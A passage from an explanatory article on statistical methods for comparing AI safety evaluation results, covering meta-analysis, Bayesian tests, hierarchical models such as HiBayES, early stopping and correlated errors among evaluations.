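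fixed-effect mean = (sum of *w* × *d*) / (sum of *w*),

standard error = 1 / √(sum of *w*).

For the ten-evaluation table, the weighted mean is 0.91 points, with a standard error of 0.40 and a p-value of 0.024. The weighted mean is far below the plain mean of 3.03 because evaluation 8 is so imprecise that it gets only 1% of the weight. Evaluation 9, a small loss, gets 26%. The result still depends on evaluation 8, which contributes 29% of the estimate. Without it, the weighted mean would be 0.66 and the p-value 0.11.

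The usual justification for these weights is that all ten evaluations measure the same true effect and differ only by chance. That is not credible here. The statistic *Q* checks it by adding up the squared distances from the fixed-effect mean, each multiplied by its weight:

*Q* = sum of *w* × (*d* − fixed-effect mean)².

If the true effects were all equal, *Q* would be about 9, one less than the number of evaluations. Its actual value is 63.2, which chance would produce less than once in a billion times. A related measure, *I*², estimates how much of the variation in the observed effects is due to real differences:

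*I*² = (*Q* − 9) / *Q* = 86%.

*I*² is easy to misread as the size of those differences. If every evaluation had ten times as many items, sampling noise would shrink and *I*² would rise to about 98%, even if the true effects had not changed. The heterogeneity τ, the standard deviation of the true effects, is more informative because it is in points. The simplest way to estimate it, which DerSimonian and Laird introduced in 1986, is

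τ² = (*Q* − 9) / (sum of *w* − sum of *w*² / sum of *w*).

This gives τ² = 54.2/5.15 = 10.5, so τ is 3.2 points.

A *random-effects* meta-analysis assumes that the true effects vary around an average, usually in a normal distribution, and estimates that average. The formulas are the same, except that each weight becomes

*w* = 1 / (SE² + τ²).

Adding the same τ² to every variance makes the weights more equal. Evaluation 8's weight rises from 1% to 5%, and evaluation 9's falls from 26% to 12%. The mean increases to 2.06 points, but its standard error nearly triples to 1.17. The p-value is 0.078, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.2 to 4.4.

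Even this interval is too narrow. DerSimonian and Laird's estimate of τ gives most weight to the precise evaluations, whose effects are all small, and little to evaluations 8 and 10, which are noisy and extreme. Deeks and colleagues report that other estimates perform better in simulations. Cochrane's software now uses *restricted maximum likelihood* by default, which finds the τ that makes the observed spread most probable after allowing for the mean also being an estimate. For these ten evaluations, it gives a τ of 7.3 instead of 3.2. Deeks and colleagues also recommend adjusting the interval for the uncertainty in τ, which usually widens it. With both changes, the mean is 2.67, its standard error is 2.58 and the p-value is 0.33.

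Deeks and colleagues advise against choosing between the two versions by testing for heterogeneity, because such a test often misses real variation when there are few studies. The choice should depend on the question. Some statisticians defend the fixed-effect mean even when the true effects differ, as a precision-weighted average of the studies included, but it can't support a claim about other studies. *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses* looked at 31 Cochrane reviews whose authors had not chosen the random-effects version. In 26 of them, the true effects may have varied at least moderately between studies, yet the authors gave no reason for their choice. Ignoring the variation made their confidence intervals too narrow.

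### Why the p-values differ

The results for the average effect in the ten-evaluation table cover a wide range:

| Method | Mean effect | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean, for these ten evaluations only | 3.03 | 0.64 | 0.000002 |
| Fixed-effect mean | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.024 |
| Random-effects mean, simple version | 2.06 | 1.17 | 0.078 |
| Random-effects mean, recommended version | 2.67 | 2.58 | 0.33 |
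| Paired t-test | 3.03 | 2.80 | 0.31 |
| Wilcoxon test | – | – | 0.13 |

The plain mean and the t-test use the same estimate, but their p-values differ by a factor of more than 100,000 because they treat variation between evaluations differently. If the conclusion covers only these ten evaluations, the only uncertainty is in each measured effect, and the standard error is 0.64. The standard error rises to 2.80 if the conclusion extends to similar evaluations, because a different selection might not include anything like evaluation 8.

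The weights explain most of the remaining differences. The extreme effect on evaluation 8 gets a tenth of the weight in the plain mean but only a hundredth in the fixed-effect mean. As the estimate of τ grows, the random-effects weights become almost equal and the result approaches that of the t-test. The Wilcoxon test gives a lower p-value than the t-test because it uses the ranks of the effects, so evaluation 8 counts only as the largest of ten.

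A company that cares only about these ten evaluations, and values a point equally on each, has very strong evidence that its new model is better on average, even with the loss on evaluation 10 included. Researchers who want to claim that the model would do better on other evaluations have no significant result from any suitable test. They also can't look at the results and then choose the row with the smallest p-value.

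### The prediction interval

A random-effects mean, however precise, does not show how much the effect varies from one evaluation to another. A *prediction interval* gives a range for the true effect on one new evaluation of the same kind. If *M* is the random-effects mean, the 95% interval is

*M* ± *t* × √(τ² + SE(*M*)²),

where *t* comes from the same distribution as in the t-test. For the ten-evaluation table, the simple version of the random-effects model gives an interval from −5.9 to 10.0 points. (This uses two fewer degrees of freedom than there are evaluations, as in the original 2009 proposal. Deeks and colleagues subtract only one, which gives −5.7 to 9.9.) The intervention might therefore do substantial harm on the next evaluation, even if it helps on average.

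More evaluations would make the estimate of the mean more precise without removing this variation. With 100 evaluations and the same mean and τ, the confidence interval for the mean would run from about 1.3 to 2.8, which would leave little doubt that the method helps on average. The prediction interval would still run from about −4.4 to 8.5.

*Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* (Mátrai, Kói and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. In seven trials of the antidepressant vortioxetine, patients' scores on a depression scale fell 3.57 points more than with a placebo (confidence interval 2.17 to 4.97). The average benefit was clear, but most versions of the prediction interval included zero. One ran from a benefit of 8.1 points to a harm of 0.9.

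They also warn that a particular 95% prediction interval may not cover 95% of the true effects, because coverage is only supposed to average 95% over many meta-analyses. In simulations with few studies, many intervals covered more than 99% of the true effects, while a few covered less than 60%. Most of the methods they tested also averaged less than 95% coverage when there were few studies.

The interval for the ten-evaluation table is almost certainly too narrow. It ends at 10.0, but the confidence interval for evaluation 8 starts at 18.2. With the restricted maximum likelihood estimate of τ, the prediction interval runs from about −15 to 20. Neither interval is very reliable, because both assume that the true effects are normally distributed, and eight modest effects plus two extreme ones don't look much like a normal distribution.

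*Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues, 2025) proposes also reporting the expected proportion of comparable studies with a relevant benefit or harm. If any effect below zero counts as harm, the simple estimate of τ implies that the intervention would make the model less safe on about 26% of similar evaluations, and the restricted maximum likelihood estimate implies about 36%. Both figures come from the same ten effects, which are too few to show whether evaluation 8 is a rare exception or large differences between evaluations are common.

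## Bayesian models and where their answers differ

Bayesian methods give the probability that the intervention works, but they need a prior. A p-value is not that probability, however many evaluations go into it. On the ten-evaluation table, some Bayesian answers match the frequentist ones almost exactly, while others depend heavily on how much the analyst expects effects to vary between evaluations.

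### The case against significance tests

In *Time for a Change* (2017), Benavoli, Corani and two colleagues urged machine-learning researchers to abandon significance tests. One of those colleagues, Demšar, had recommended one, the Wilcoxon test, in 2006. The paper's main example compares two classifiers, naive Bayes and a refinement of it called AODE, on 54 datasets.

Benavoli and colleagues' most serious criticism is that a p-value is not the probability researchers want. That is correct, but with a flat prior, the probability they want can often be calculated from the p-value. The simple random-effects analysis of the ten-evaluation table gave a two-sided p-value of 0.078. Half of that is 0.039, and one minus 0.039 is 0.961. This is also the posterior probability that the mean effect is positive if the analyst keeps the same estimate of τ and uses a flat prior for the mean. Benavoli and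 colleagues acknowledge the same match in their own test for a single dataset, but argue that the Bayesian interpretation of the number still supports better decisions.

They also object that the null hypothesis of no difference is practically always false, because two different classifiers never have exactly the same accuracy. A test with enough data will therefore reject it even when the difference is trivial. On a dataset about hepatitis, the p-value fell from 0.077 to 0.048 when they used 100 repeated accuracy measurements instead of 15, although the differences were all below one percentage point. But a safety team that rejects zero still learns the direction of the effect, and a confidence interval shows whether the effect is trivial. Two related complaints are that a p-value mixes effect size with sample size and that it hides the uncertainty. Both are good reasons to report a confidence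 interval alongside the p-value.

Another objection is that the 0.05 cut-off has no principled basis. Benavoli and colleagues accept a conclusion when its posterior probability exceeds 0.95, which looks equally conventional, but they show how to derive such a threshold from the losses assigned to each outcome. If a wrong verdict is 20 times as bad as no verdict, a verdict is worth giving only when its probability is above 95%. A safety team might think that wrongly calling a model safer is 100 times as bad as giving no verdict, and it would then need a probability above 99%. Someone still has to choose the losses, but they are easier to debate than a significance level.

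A p-value depends on the researchers' intentions. If they had planned a different rule for when to stop collecting data, the same results would have a different p-value. Benavoli and colleagues consider this a defect, but many frequentists think it protects against people who keep testing until they like the result.

### The region of practical equivalence

Benavoli and colleagues apply a region of practical equivalence to the posterior to show that two models are equally safe, which a non-significant result can't do. This gives the probabilities that the effect is above, inside or below the region.

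Evaluation 5 has an effect of 0.5 and a standard error of 1.0. With a flat prior and a region of practical equivalence from −1 to +1, the probability of a gain that matters is 31%, of practical equivalence 62%, and of a loss that matters 7%. The result is not significant, and the data are also too noisy to establish equivalence.

Benavoli and colleagues compared five classifiers in pairs on each of the 54 datasets, for a total of 540 comparisons. Using a t-test, they found no significant difference in 341 of them. They also used a Bayesian test that counted differences within one percentage point as practically equivalent. With this test, they found practical equivalence in 74 of those 341 comparisons. Of the 199 comparisons with a significant difference, the Bayesian test showed a practical difference in 142 and equivalence in 6, and was inconclusive in 51.

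These extra verdicts come from the region, which a frequentist can also use. Wainer (2022), in *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms*, notes that frequentist equivalence tests exist but are uncommon in computing. Such a test declares equivalence if it rejects both a gain and a loss larger than the region allows. In the 540 comparisons, the prior made the posterior numerically identical to the distribution behind the t-test, so a frequentist equivalence test at the 0.05 level would have declared equivalence in at least the same cases.

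The width of the region matters more than the choice of school. Wainer points out that Benavoli and colleagues do not justify their one-point region, and that a one-point difference means little at an accuracy of 79% but a lot at 98%. The problem is worse for rare and dangerous failures. If a model's rate of giving weapons advice rises from 0.4% to 1.2%, the failures have tripled, but the 0.8-point change is inside a one-point region. Such an evaluation needs a much narrower region, or one defined by the ratio of the two failure rates.

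### Bayesian sign and signed-rank tests

The *Bayesian sign test* estimates the share of similar evaluations on which the trained model would win in the long run. With a uniform prior, every share from 0% to 100% is equally plausible beforehand. After eight wins and two losses in the ten-evaluation table, the posterior is a Beta(9, 3) distribution, and the probability that the share exceeds one half is

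1 − 67/2,048 = 0.967.

This is the probability that wins outnumber losses in the long run. The chance of winning the next evaluation is the posterior mean, 9/12 or 75%.

A uniform prior has the same effect as adding one imaginary win and one imaginary loss to the table. Adding only the loss gives a probability of 0.945, which is exactly one minus the one-sided p-value of the ordinary sign test. Adding only the win gives 0.989, so a single imaginary evaluation visibly changes the result when there are only ten real ones.

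The test can also count practical ties. With a region from −1 to +1 point, the counts are six better, two equivalent and two worse. If the prior adds one imaginary evaluation to each group, the results are:

| Claim about similar evaluations | Posterior probability |
|---|---|
| Gains that matter are more common than losses that matter | 0.91 |
| Gains that matter are the most common of the three outcomes | 0.84 |
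| Gains that matter are more common than the other two outcomes combined | 0.61 |

The last two claims are easy to confuse. Benavoli and colleagues give a formula for the most common outcome but describe it as more probable than the other two together.

This test sorts the evaluations by their observed effects, so it ignores how uncertain each effect is. Evaluation 2 has an observed effect of +1.0, which is on the edge of the region, and the test counts it as equivalent. But its standard error is 1.0, so the probability that its true effect is inside the region is only 48%.

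The *Bayesian signed-rank test* takes more account of how large the effects are by averaging them in pairs. Ten evaluations form 55 pairs if each is also paired with itself. In the table, 35 of these averages are above +1, 10 are within the region and 10 are below −1. To represent uncertainty about which kinds of evaluation are common, the test repeatedly gives the ten evaluations random weights and recalculates the shares of averages above, within and below the region. Leaving aside the small influence of the prior, these shares average 64%, 18% and 18%.

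Unlike the ordinary Wilcoxon test, this version does not require the effects to be symmetric, but it is just as insensitive to a very large loss on one evaluation. If the loss on evaluation 10 were 90 points instead of 9, only one of the 55 pairs would change category.

### Comparing several methods by wins

Wainer extends win-counting to several methods at once with the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank sports teams. Each method has a merit *w*, and the probability that method *i* beats method *j* on an evaluation is

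*w*ᵢ / (*w*ᵢ + *w*ⱼ).

The logarithms of the methods' merits share a normal prior centred on zero, and the data help determine its width. This pulls the estimated merits towards each other. Wainer calls two methods equivalent if the probability that one beats the other is between 45% and 55%. That range needs no common scale and can apply to any metric, though Wainer admits the limits are somewhat arbitrary.

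In an example with five classifiers and 20 datasets, XGBoost has an estimated 56% probability of beating a support vector machine on a given dataset. The posterior probability that the true value is above 50% is 82%. Wainer calls the 56% the *strong* interpretation, which forecasts how often XGBoost will win. The 82% is the *weak* interpretation, which measures confidence that XGBoost is better.

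Adding other methods hardly changes the forecasts. When Wainer compared three classifiers alone and then in a group of sixteen, the average win probabilities differed by only 0.006. But the confidence that one was better tended to rise when the other thirteen were included. One likely reason is that sixteen methods produce 120 pairwise results per dataset, and the model treats them as independent. If A beats B and B beats C on one dataset, A must also beat C, so the third result adds no information.

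Like the sign test, the model also doesn't account for how large each win or loss is. Under Wainer's region, a safety method would count as equivalent to its rival if it won half the time by one point and lost the other half by twenty.

### The hierarchical model line by line

A *hierarchical model* uses both the effects and their standard errors. It has four parts, where "~" means "is drawn from":

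- Observed effect ~ Normal(θ, SE). What the team measures on an evaluation is the true effect θ plus sampling error.
- θ ~ Normal(μ, τ). The true effects vary around a population mean μ, and τ is the heterogeneity.
- μ has a prior, which expresses how large the average benefit might plausibly be.
- τ has a prior, which expresses how much the effects might plausibly vary.

The first two lines are the same as in a random-effects meta-analysis, and the Bayesian model adds the priors. If the analyst fixes τ at the simple estimate of 3.2 points and gives μ a flat prior, the probability that the mean effect is positive is 0.96, as calculated above.

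For a new evaluation, the probability of a positive true effect is only about 0.73, because that effect also varies around the mean.

The model also revises the estimate for each evaluation, which is called *partial pooling*. It combines the observed effect with a normal prior whose mean is the estimated population mean, 2.06, and whose standard deviation is τ. Precise results hardly change, so evaluation 9 goes only from −1.2 to −1.0. Noisy results far from the mean move much closer to it, with evaluation 8 going from 26.0 to about 11.6 and evaluation 10 from −9.0 to about −3.9.

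Ten evaluations are too few to determine τ precisely, so fixing it makes the results look more certain than they are. The table compares the fixed value with two priors for τ, keeping the flat prior for μ. The narrower prior for τ makes values above about 5 points unlikely, and the other, which is flat, treats every value as equally plausible.

| Assumption about τ | Probability that the mean effect is positive | Probability that a new evaluation improves | Evaluation 8 after pooling | Evaluation 10 after pooling |
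|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 3.2 | 0.96 | 0.73 | +11.6 | −3.9 |
| Half-normal prior with scale 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.68 | +16.7 | −5.9 |
| Flat prior | 0.84 | 0.63 | +21.0 | −7.4 |

An analyst who required a 95% probability would accept the method in the first row and reject it in the others. Larger values of τ fit the data better, with the best fit at about 7.3, but a prior concentrated on low variation can partly override this evidence.

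The prior for μ also affects the answer. An analyst who expects most safety methods to change the average by less than two points in either direction might choose a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With τ again fixed at 3.2, this prior lowers the probability that the mean effect is positive from 0.96 to 0.87.

Two Bayesian analyses of the same data can disagree. Benavoli and colleagues compared AODE with a decision-tree program on 54 datasets, using a Bayesian signed-rank test and a hierarchical model. The signed-rank test gave a 91% probability that AODE was practically better and a 3% probability that the two were practically equivalent. The hierarchical model gave a 46% probability that AODE was better and a 51% probability of equivalence. They prefer the hierarchical model because it also uses the uncertainty within each dataset. The Wilcoxon test's p-value for this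 pair was 0.077, so a frequentist would have called the result inconclusive.

### Whether to shrink a safety regression

With τ fixed at 3.2, partial pooling cuts the estimated loss on evaluation 10 by more than half. Some reduction is justified, because the worst of ten noisy results is usually due in part to bad luck. Benavoli and colleagues report that pooled estimates are more accurate than separate ones, even when the assumed distribution of true effects is quite wrong. A team that treated every raw loss as the true loss would overreact to many of them.

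But that accuracy is an average over all the evaluations, and a safety team may care mostly about one. Pooling treats the evaluations as interchangeable before the results are in, and the model has no information about what each one measures unless the analyst supplies it. If evaluation 10 measures help with weapons and the others measure flattery or careless medical advice, it is unclear why modest gains on the others should make the weapons result look better.

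Pooling can change a release decision. Using evaluation 10 alone, with a flat prior, the probability that the true loss exceeds 5 points is 91%. After pooling with τ fixed at 3.2, it is 31%. A developer who blocks any release with a probable loss of more than 5 points would block this one based on the raw result but approve it based on the pooled one. Under both analyses there is probably some loss, since the pooled probability of a negative effect is still 96%.

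The table also contains evidence that the pooling is too strong. Under the model with τ at 3.2, an evaluation as noisy as number 8 should give an observed effect within about 10 points of the mean 95% of the time. Evaluation 8's observed effect is 24 points above the mean. After pooling, its 95% interval runs from about 6 to 17, entirely below the original interval, which started at 18. A normal distribution with that τ does not describe these effects, and evaluation 10 also fits it poorly.

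Benavoli and colleagues reduce this problem by drawing the true effects from Student's *t* distribution, which allows more extreme values and so shrinks them less toward the mean. An analyst can also put severe and mild failures in separate groups, each with its own mean, though a group with only one or two evaluations provides little data for estimating that mean.

Shrinking a loss is therefore reasonable for predicting the result of repeating the evaluation, if the evaluations are similar and the model fits. But it is dangerous to dismiss a severe regression because the model shrinks it. The team can report the raw and pooled estimates side by side and then test evaluation 10 on more items. With four times as many items, its standard error would be 1.5, and if the loss were still 9 points, the pooled estimate would be about −7.1.

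### HiBayES and other recent uses

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has developed software for analysing evaluations with hierarchical models, described in *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). The models group repeated answers by item, items by subdomain (such as a particular coding test), and subdomains by domain (such as coding or reasoning). The software estimates scores at each level and pulls those at lower levels towards those at higher levels. It works directly with passes and failures, so it does not need the normal approximation that a t-test relies on.

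In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed about 47% of 1,257 coding items and 84% of 6,768 reasoning items. A plain average over all items is about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The HiBayES estimate of overall performance falls midway between the two domain scores. That is a more sensible summary if the domains matter equally, but averaging the two scores would also give the midpoint. Luettgau and colleagues accept this but object that such an average lacks a reliable standard error.

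In a comparison of the same model with GPT-4o on four evaluations, t-tests showed significant differences on two, and HiBayES showed clear differences on the same two. UK AISI's *HiBayES*, a web summary of the work, also describes the results as similar to those from t-tests.

Luettgau and colleagues recommend stating priors openly so that others can criticise them. In the comparison with GPT-4o, the prior for the spread between domains is a half-normal distribution with a scale of 0.1 in log-odds. For scores near 50%, that is only about 2.5 points, the width of the narrower prior in the table above, yet the coding and reasoning scores in this example differ by tens of points. Thousands of items easily override the prior, but with twenty items per evaluation, the setting where Luettgau and colleagues expect the method to be most useful, the same prior could pull very different scores together.

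Their rule that two models perform equivalently if the narrower of their intervals lies entirely inside the wider one is also unreliable. Suppose one model passes 50 of 100 items, with an interval from 40% to 60%, and another passes 550 of 1,000, with an interval from 52% to 58%. Under this rule, the models count as equivalent, although the difference could be anything from −5 to +15 points. The first interval contains the second only because it is wide, which is a sign of too little data. Equivalence requires the interval for the *difference* to fit inside a region of practical equivalence.

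*Fusion or Confusion?* (Rheude, Eils and Wild, 2025) also used that stricter approach. It tested 19 published methods for combining several kinds of data, such as X-rays and laboratory results, against a simple baseline on nine datasets, using the hierarchical test of Benavoli and colleagues with a region of practical equivalence of one percentage point. No method had more than about a 30% probability of being practically better than the baseline, and the strongest competitors had about a 70% probability of being practically equivalent to it. These probabilities are more informative than a list of non-significant p-values, though 70% is far from proof of equivalence.

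*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares Bayesian hierarchical models with simple confidence intervals and with the *bootstrap*, which repeatedly resamples the data. In an evaluation of AI agents, the estimated effect of extra reasoning was four times less sensitive to the amount of data under the hierarchical model than under a bootstrap that resampled whole groups of results. Stable estimates are useful when tests are expensive, but a strong prior also makes estimates stable, even if they are wrong.

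A hierarchical model can also correct the error bars. Buran and Čadek found in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that results from repeated runs of an evaluation often vary more than they would if passes and failures were independent. Adding one parameter for this extra variation made their model fit much better on both a mathematics competition and a test of tool use. If a safety team's standard errors leave out this variation, partial pooling will give too much weight to the individual evaluations.

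### What each school guarantees

A frequentist test at the 0.05 level limits the false positive rate to 5% without using a prior, when the null hypothesis is true and the test's other assumptions hold.

The guarantee of a Bayesian analysis depends on the prior. If the true effects of the methods a team tests follow the team's prior, about 95% of the conclusions with a posterior probability of 95% will be correct. If the prior assumes that large benefits are common but most methods do nothing, far fewer will be correct.

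The difference matters most when a team can stop early. In the earlier example, a team with a useless method added evaluations one at a time, from ten up to twenty, until the sign test was significant. If it instead stops when the Bayesian sign test with a uniform prior gives a probability above 97.5% for either model, it will wrongly declare a winner 12% of the time, an error rate that a frequentist would consider unacceptable.

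A Bayesian would reply that the posterior depends only on the prior and the data, not on why the team stopped, which is called the *stopping rule principle*. If the long-run share of wins varied uniformly from one method to another, the stated probabilities would be correct on average even with early stopping. The 12% is the error rate for methods that have no effect, to which a uniform prior assigns zero probability. The reply is logically sound, but a safety team may realistically be testing a method that has almost no effect. The team should either use a prior that gives such methods substantial weight or check by simulation how often its stopping rule leads to a wrong conclusion.

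*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), also from AISI, applies early stopping to a narrower task. Its method stops testing a model on an evaluation once the 97% interval for the model's score is narrower than five points, or once more data barely narrows that interval. Stopping on precision gives no direct incentive to wait for a favourable result. In nine experiments, the method would have saved between 57% and 97% of the planned trials. Scores changed by an average of +0.0003 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the interval for that average was well within ±0.02, although three of the nine experiments were undecided when analysed separately.

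In a simulation, Pilditch's intervals with a nominal 94% probability contained the true value only about 80% of the time. Pilditch distinguishes this frequentist coverage from the promised interval width, but someone using the interval to decide whether a model is safe will probably care about both. When the measured success rate falls below 1%, the method multiplies the interval width by five before checking whether to stop, so testing continues for longer when a model may have a rare but dangerous ability.

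### Two kinds of misreading

Bayesian results are supposed to be easier to interpret. Arawjo's statistical software for AI evaluation is frequentist, but Arawjo accepts that posterior probabilities are closer to what practitioners already think a confidence interval means, and calls a Bayesian version an exciting direction for future work.

But people can misread a posterior too. *Bayesian comparison of learning algorithms for dummies*, a guide to the baycomp software for these tests, imagines that algorithm A beats B on 30 of 50 datasets. It first asks how likely A is to do better on a new dataset, which is about 60%. It then explains how to count the posterior samples in which A wins more than half the time, and calls the result the chance that A is better. With a uniform prior, that figure would be about 92%. Both numbers are correct, but a reader could easily mistake the 92% chance that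 A wins more than half the time for the chance that A wins on the next dataset.

A similar mistake with the ten-evaluation table is to read 0.96, the probability that the mean effect is positive, as the chance of improvement on the next evaluation, which is 0.73. A clear report gives each probability with the claim it applies to, such as "the average effect over similar evaluations is positive" or "the next evaluation will show a true gain of more than one point".

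### Where the schools agree

Bayesian and frequentist methods give nearly the same answer when data are plentiful and the analysts make the same assumptions about variation. In the OpenAI study, the trained model won 44 of 53 evaluations. If the evaluations are independent, the posterior probability that it would lose most similar evaluations is less than one in a million, and the ordinary sign test gives equally strong evidence. NIST compared simple averages with models that include variation between questions, on real and simulated data. The estimated scores were similar when the models fitted well, and the models estimated uncertainty more efficiently.

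On the ten-evaluation table, the choice between a τ of 3.2 and a τ of 7.3 matters more than the choice between frequentist and Bayesian methods. Using the larger τ raises the frequentist p-value from 0.078 to 0.33 once the interval also allows for the uncertainty in τ, and lowers the Bayesian probability of a positive mean from 0.96 to 0.87. The two methods are most likely to really disagree when there are few evaluations, when one evaluation is both noisy and extreme, or when the team decides how much to test as it goes along.

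Neither a Bayesian nor a frequentist can learn from a single training run how much runs vary. A Bayesian can add that variation to the model, but its size has to come from a prior or another study. If random variation between runs shifts all ten effects together with a standard deviation of 3 points, the probability that the method helps on average falls from 0.96 to about 0.74. A frequentist who includes the same variation in the standard error gets a one-sided p-value of 0.26.

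## Dependence among evaluations

Most of the statistical tests so far treat the evaluations as independent. For example, the p-value of about one in a million for the OpenAI model's 44 wins was calculated as if the 53 results were separate coin tosses. If whatever raises one result also tends to raise the others, the set provides less evidence than its size suggests. The size of this reduction depends on a correlation that studies rarely report and that is easy to confuse with two others.

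### Three correlations

A researcher could test many models on an evaluation of deception and one of sycophancy to check whether *scores* are correlated across models, meaning that the models that deceive less also flatter less. The researcher could also try many training methods to check whether *true effects* are correlated across interventions, meaning that the methods that reduce deception most also reduce flattery most.

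The third correlation is between the *errors* in a single comparison. If the same study of the same method were repeated many times, with new training runs, items and grading, each estimated effect would sometimes be too high and sometimes too low. The errors are correlated if the sycophancy estimate tends to be too high when the deception estimate is.

| Correlation of | What varies | Question it helps to answer |
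|---|---|---|
| Scores | The model | Do the two evaluations rank models alike? |
| True effects | The intervention | Does a method that helps with one behaviour usually help with the other? |
| Errors | Repetitions of one comparison | Do the two results count as separate evidence? |

Correlated errors are the only kind of dependence that directly invalidates a test that assumes independence, because the results consist entirely of error under the null hypothesis of no effect. If a claim concerns only two finished models, two deception evaluations that use different items may have independent errors even if they rank every model identically. Scores calculated from the same answers may share much of their error, even when they rank models quite differently.

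Medical statisticians make the same distinction when trials measure several outcomes. *Multivariate meta-analysis using individual participant data* gives the example of drugs that lower both systolic and diastolic blood pressure. *Within-study* correlation arises because the same patients supply both readings, so an unusually responsive group raises both estimates. *Between-study* correlation arises because trials differ in ways that change the true effects on both outcomes. The covariance of two observed effects is the sum of the two parts:

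Cov(*d*₁, *d*₂) = *r*_W · SE₁ · SE₂ + *r*_B · τ₁ · τ₂,

where *r*_W is the within-study correlation and *r*_B the between-study correlation.

Trials rarely publish *r*_W. According to *Adjusting for Outcome Reporting Bias in Meta-analysis* (2026), analysts often substitute the correlation across the trials that report both outcomes, which may also reflect some of *r*_B. *Inference for correlated effect sizes using multiple univariate meta‐analyses* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2015) presents a method that doesn't need *r*_W.

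Both solutions require many trials. A comparison of one trained model with one baseline corresponds to a single trial with 53 outcomes, not 53 trials. The meta-analyses of the ten-evaluation table treat each evaluation as a trial, which is reasonable for sampling error but not for any error the evaluations share.

### Why the errors move together

Suppose the error on each evaluation has a part common to all of them, with variance *C*, and a separate part, with variance *S*. The correlation between any two errors is then

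ρ = *C* / (*C* + *S*).

**A shared training run** is the most obvious source of common error. If the run shifts every evaluation by the same amount, with the standard deviation of 3 points used earlier, then two evaluations with a standard error of 1.5 have a correlation of 9/(9 + 2.25) = 0.8. If only half of that training variance is common to all evaluations, the correlation is 0.4. Adding items makes each result more precise but also raises the correlation, because *S* shrinks and *C* does not.

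Evaluations can have **shared items** in several ways, and *Estimating within-study covariances in multivariate meta-analysis with multiple outcomes* lists the equivalents in medical trials. A trial may measure two outcomes in the same patients, count one event inside another ("death" within "death or disability"), or measure the same patients twice. Similarly, a safety team may take an honesty score and a refusal score from the same answers, report both "any violation" and "severe violation", or score a conversation after one turn and again after ten.

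When two evaluations share items, the team can calculate the correlation between their errors from its own data. If the evaluations have *n*₁ and *n*₂ items, *n*ₛ of them shared, and the item-level effects have a similar spread on shared and unshared items, the correlation is about *r* × *n*ₛ/√(*n*₁*n*₂). Here *r* is the correlation between the two scores' item-level effects on the shared items. With 200 items in each evaluation, 100 of them shared, and *r* = 0.6, the errors have a correlation of about 0.3.

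Items within one evaluation can also be near-copies, especially when someone has written many variants of one successful attack. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly prompts cluster by meaning in 15 published tests or parts of tests. All 15 scored above 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 means no clustering. They also grouped similar prompts in four tests of adversarial attacks and estimated that the usual calculation overstates the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

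If the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent prompts, it should be between 1.1 and 2.4 times the published value. Multiplying it by 2.4 would change the *z* of evaluation 10 in the table from −3.0 to −1.3.

Their corrected intervals are often narrower than the uncorrected ones, though. For one small model on one attack, the uncorrected estimate was 31% (interval 22% to 40%) and the corrected one was 26% (24% to 28%). This happens because their statistical model treats the clusters as a fixed set and uses 25 answers to each prompt to estimate the success rate in each cluster precisely. The corrected interval describes these clusters well, but it doesn't account for the chance that another set of attacks would contain different clusters.

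**A shared AI grader** can favour the trained model on every evaluation it scores, for instance if training makes answers longer or more cautious and the grader gives such answers higher scores. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected scores for 53 models on 56 tests and looked for what makes two tests rank models alike. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing an AI grader predicted similar rankings far better than measuring the same concept did. After they controlled for the grader, measuring the same concept did not predict similar rankings. These are correlations between scores, not between errors in the scores, but they suggest that AI grading influences results in similar ways across tests that are supposed to measure different things.

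Using several AI graders helps less if they are related. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from six families on questions with known answers. Some pairs failed together more often than the difficulty of the questions could explain. Judges also tended to endorse too many answers from models whose mistakes resembled their own (rank correlation of about 0.5). Giving less weight to such judges made the panel 3.5 points more accurate than a simple majority vote. Nobody knows whether the figures would be similar for safety judgements, which often have no known answer.

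### The effective number of evaluations

Suppose *T* effects each have error variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of their sum has *T* terms of σ² and *T*(*T* − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by *T*² gives the variance of the mean:

Var(mean) = (σ²/*T*) × [1 + (*T* − 1)ρ].

The first factor is the variance for independent errors, and the bracket is the *variance inflation*. Dividing *T* by the bracket gives the *effective number of evaluations*, the number of independent evaluations that would determine the mean equally well:

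*T*_eff = *T* / [1 + (*T* − 1)ρ].

As *T* grows, this number approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.2, a thousand evaluations count for no more than five independent ones.

The first seven effects in the ten-evaluation table are all small and positive, but if ρ is between about 0.2 and 0.4, they provide only as much evidence as two or three independent results. Their mean is 2.07 points. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the mean is 0.56 and *z* is 3.7, which is strong evidence of a modest improvement. If ρ is 0.5, the standard error is 1.09 and *z* is only 1.9.

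### How strongly safety scores correlate across models

Studies rarely report the correlation of errors, so people use the correlation of scores, which is easier to get. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested 13 OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, on 33 alignment evaluations. The mean rank correlation between pairs of evaluations was 0.107. When they shuffled each evaluation's scores among the models 10,000 times, the mean fell between −0.019 and 0.029 in 95% of the shuffles, so 0.107 is small but more than chance would produce.

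They also used *principal component analysis*, which finds the weighted combination of evaluations that captures the most variation between models. The first component captured 28.2% of the variation, against 15.3% to 20.8% in shuffled data. To check whether it reflected only general ability, they removed the part of each evaluation score that was predictable from science, mathematics and coding test scores. The mean correlation fell to 0.063, but the first component still captured 28.8%.

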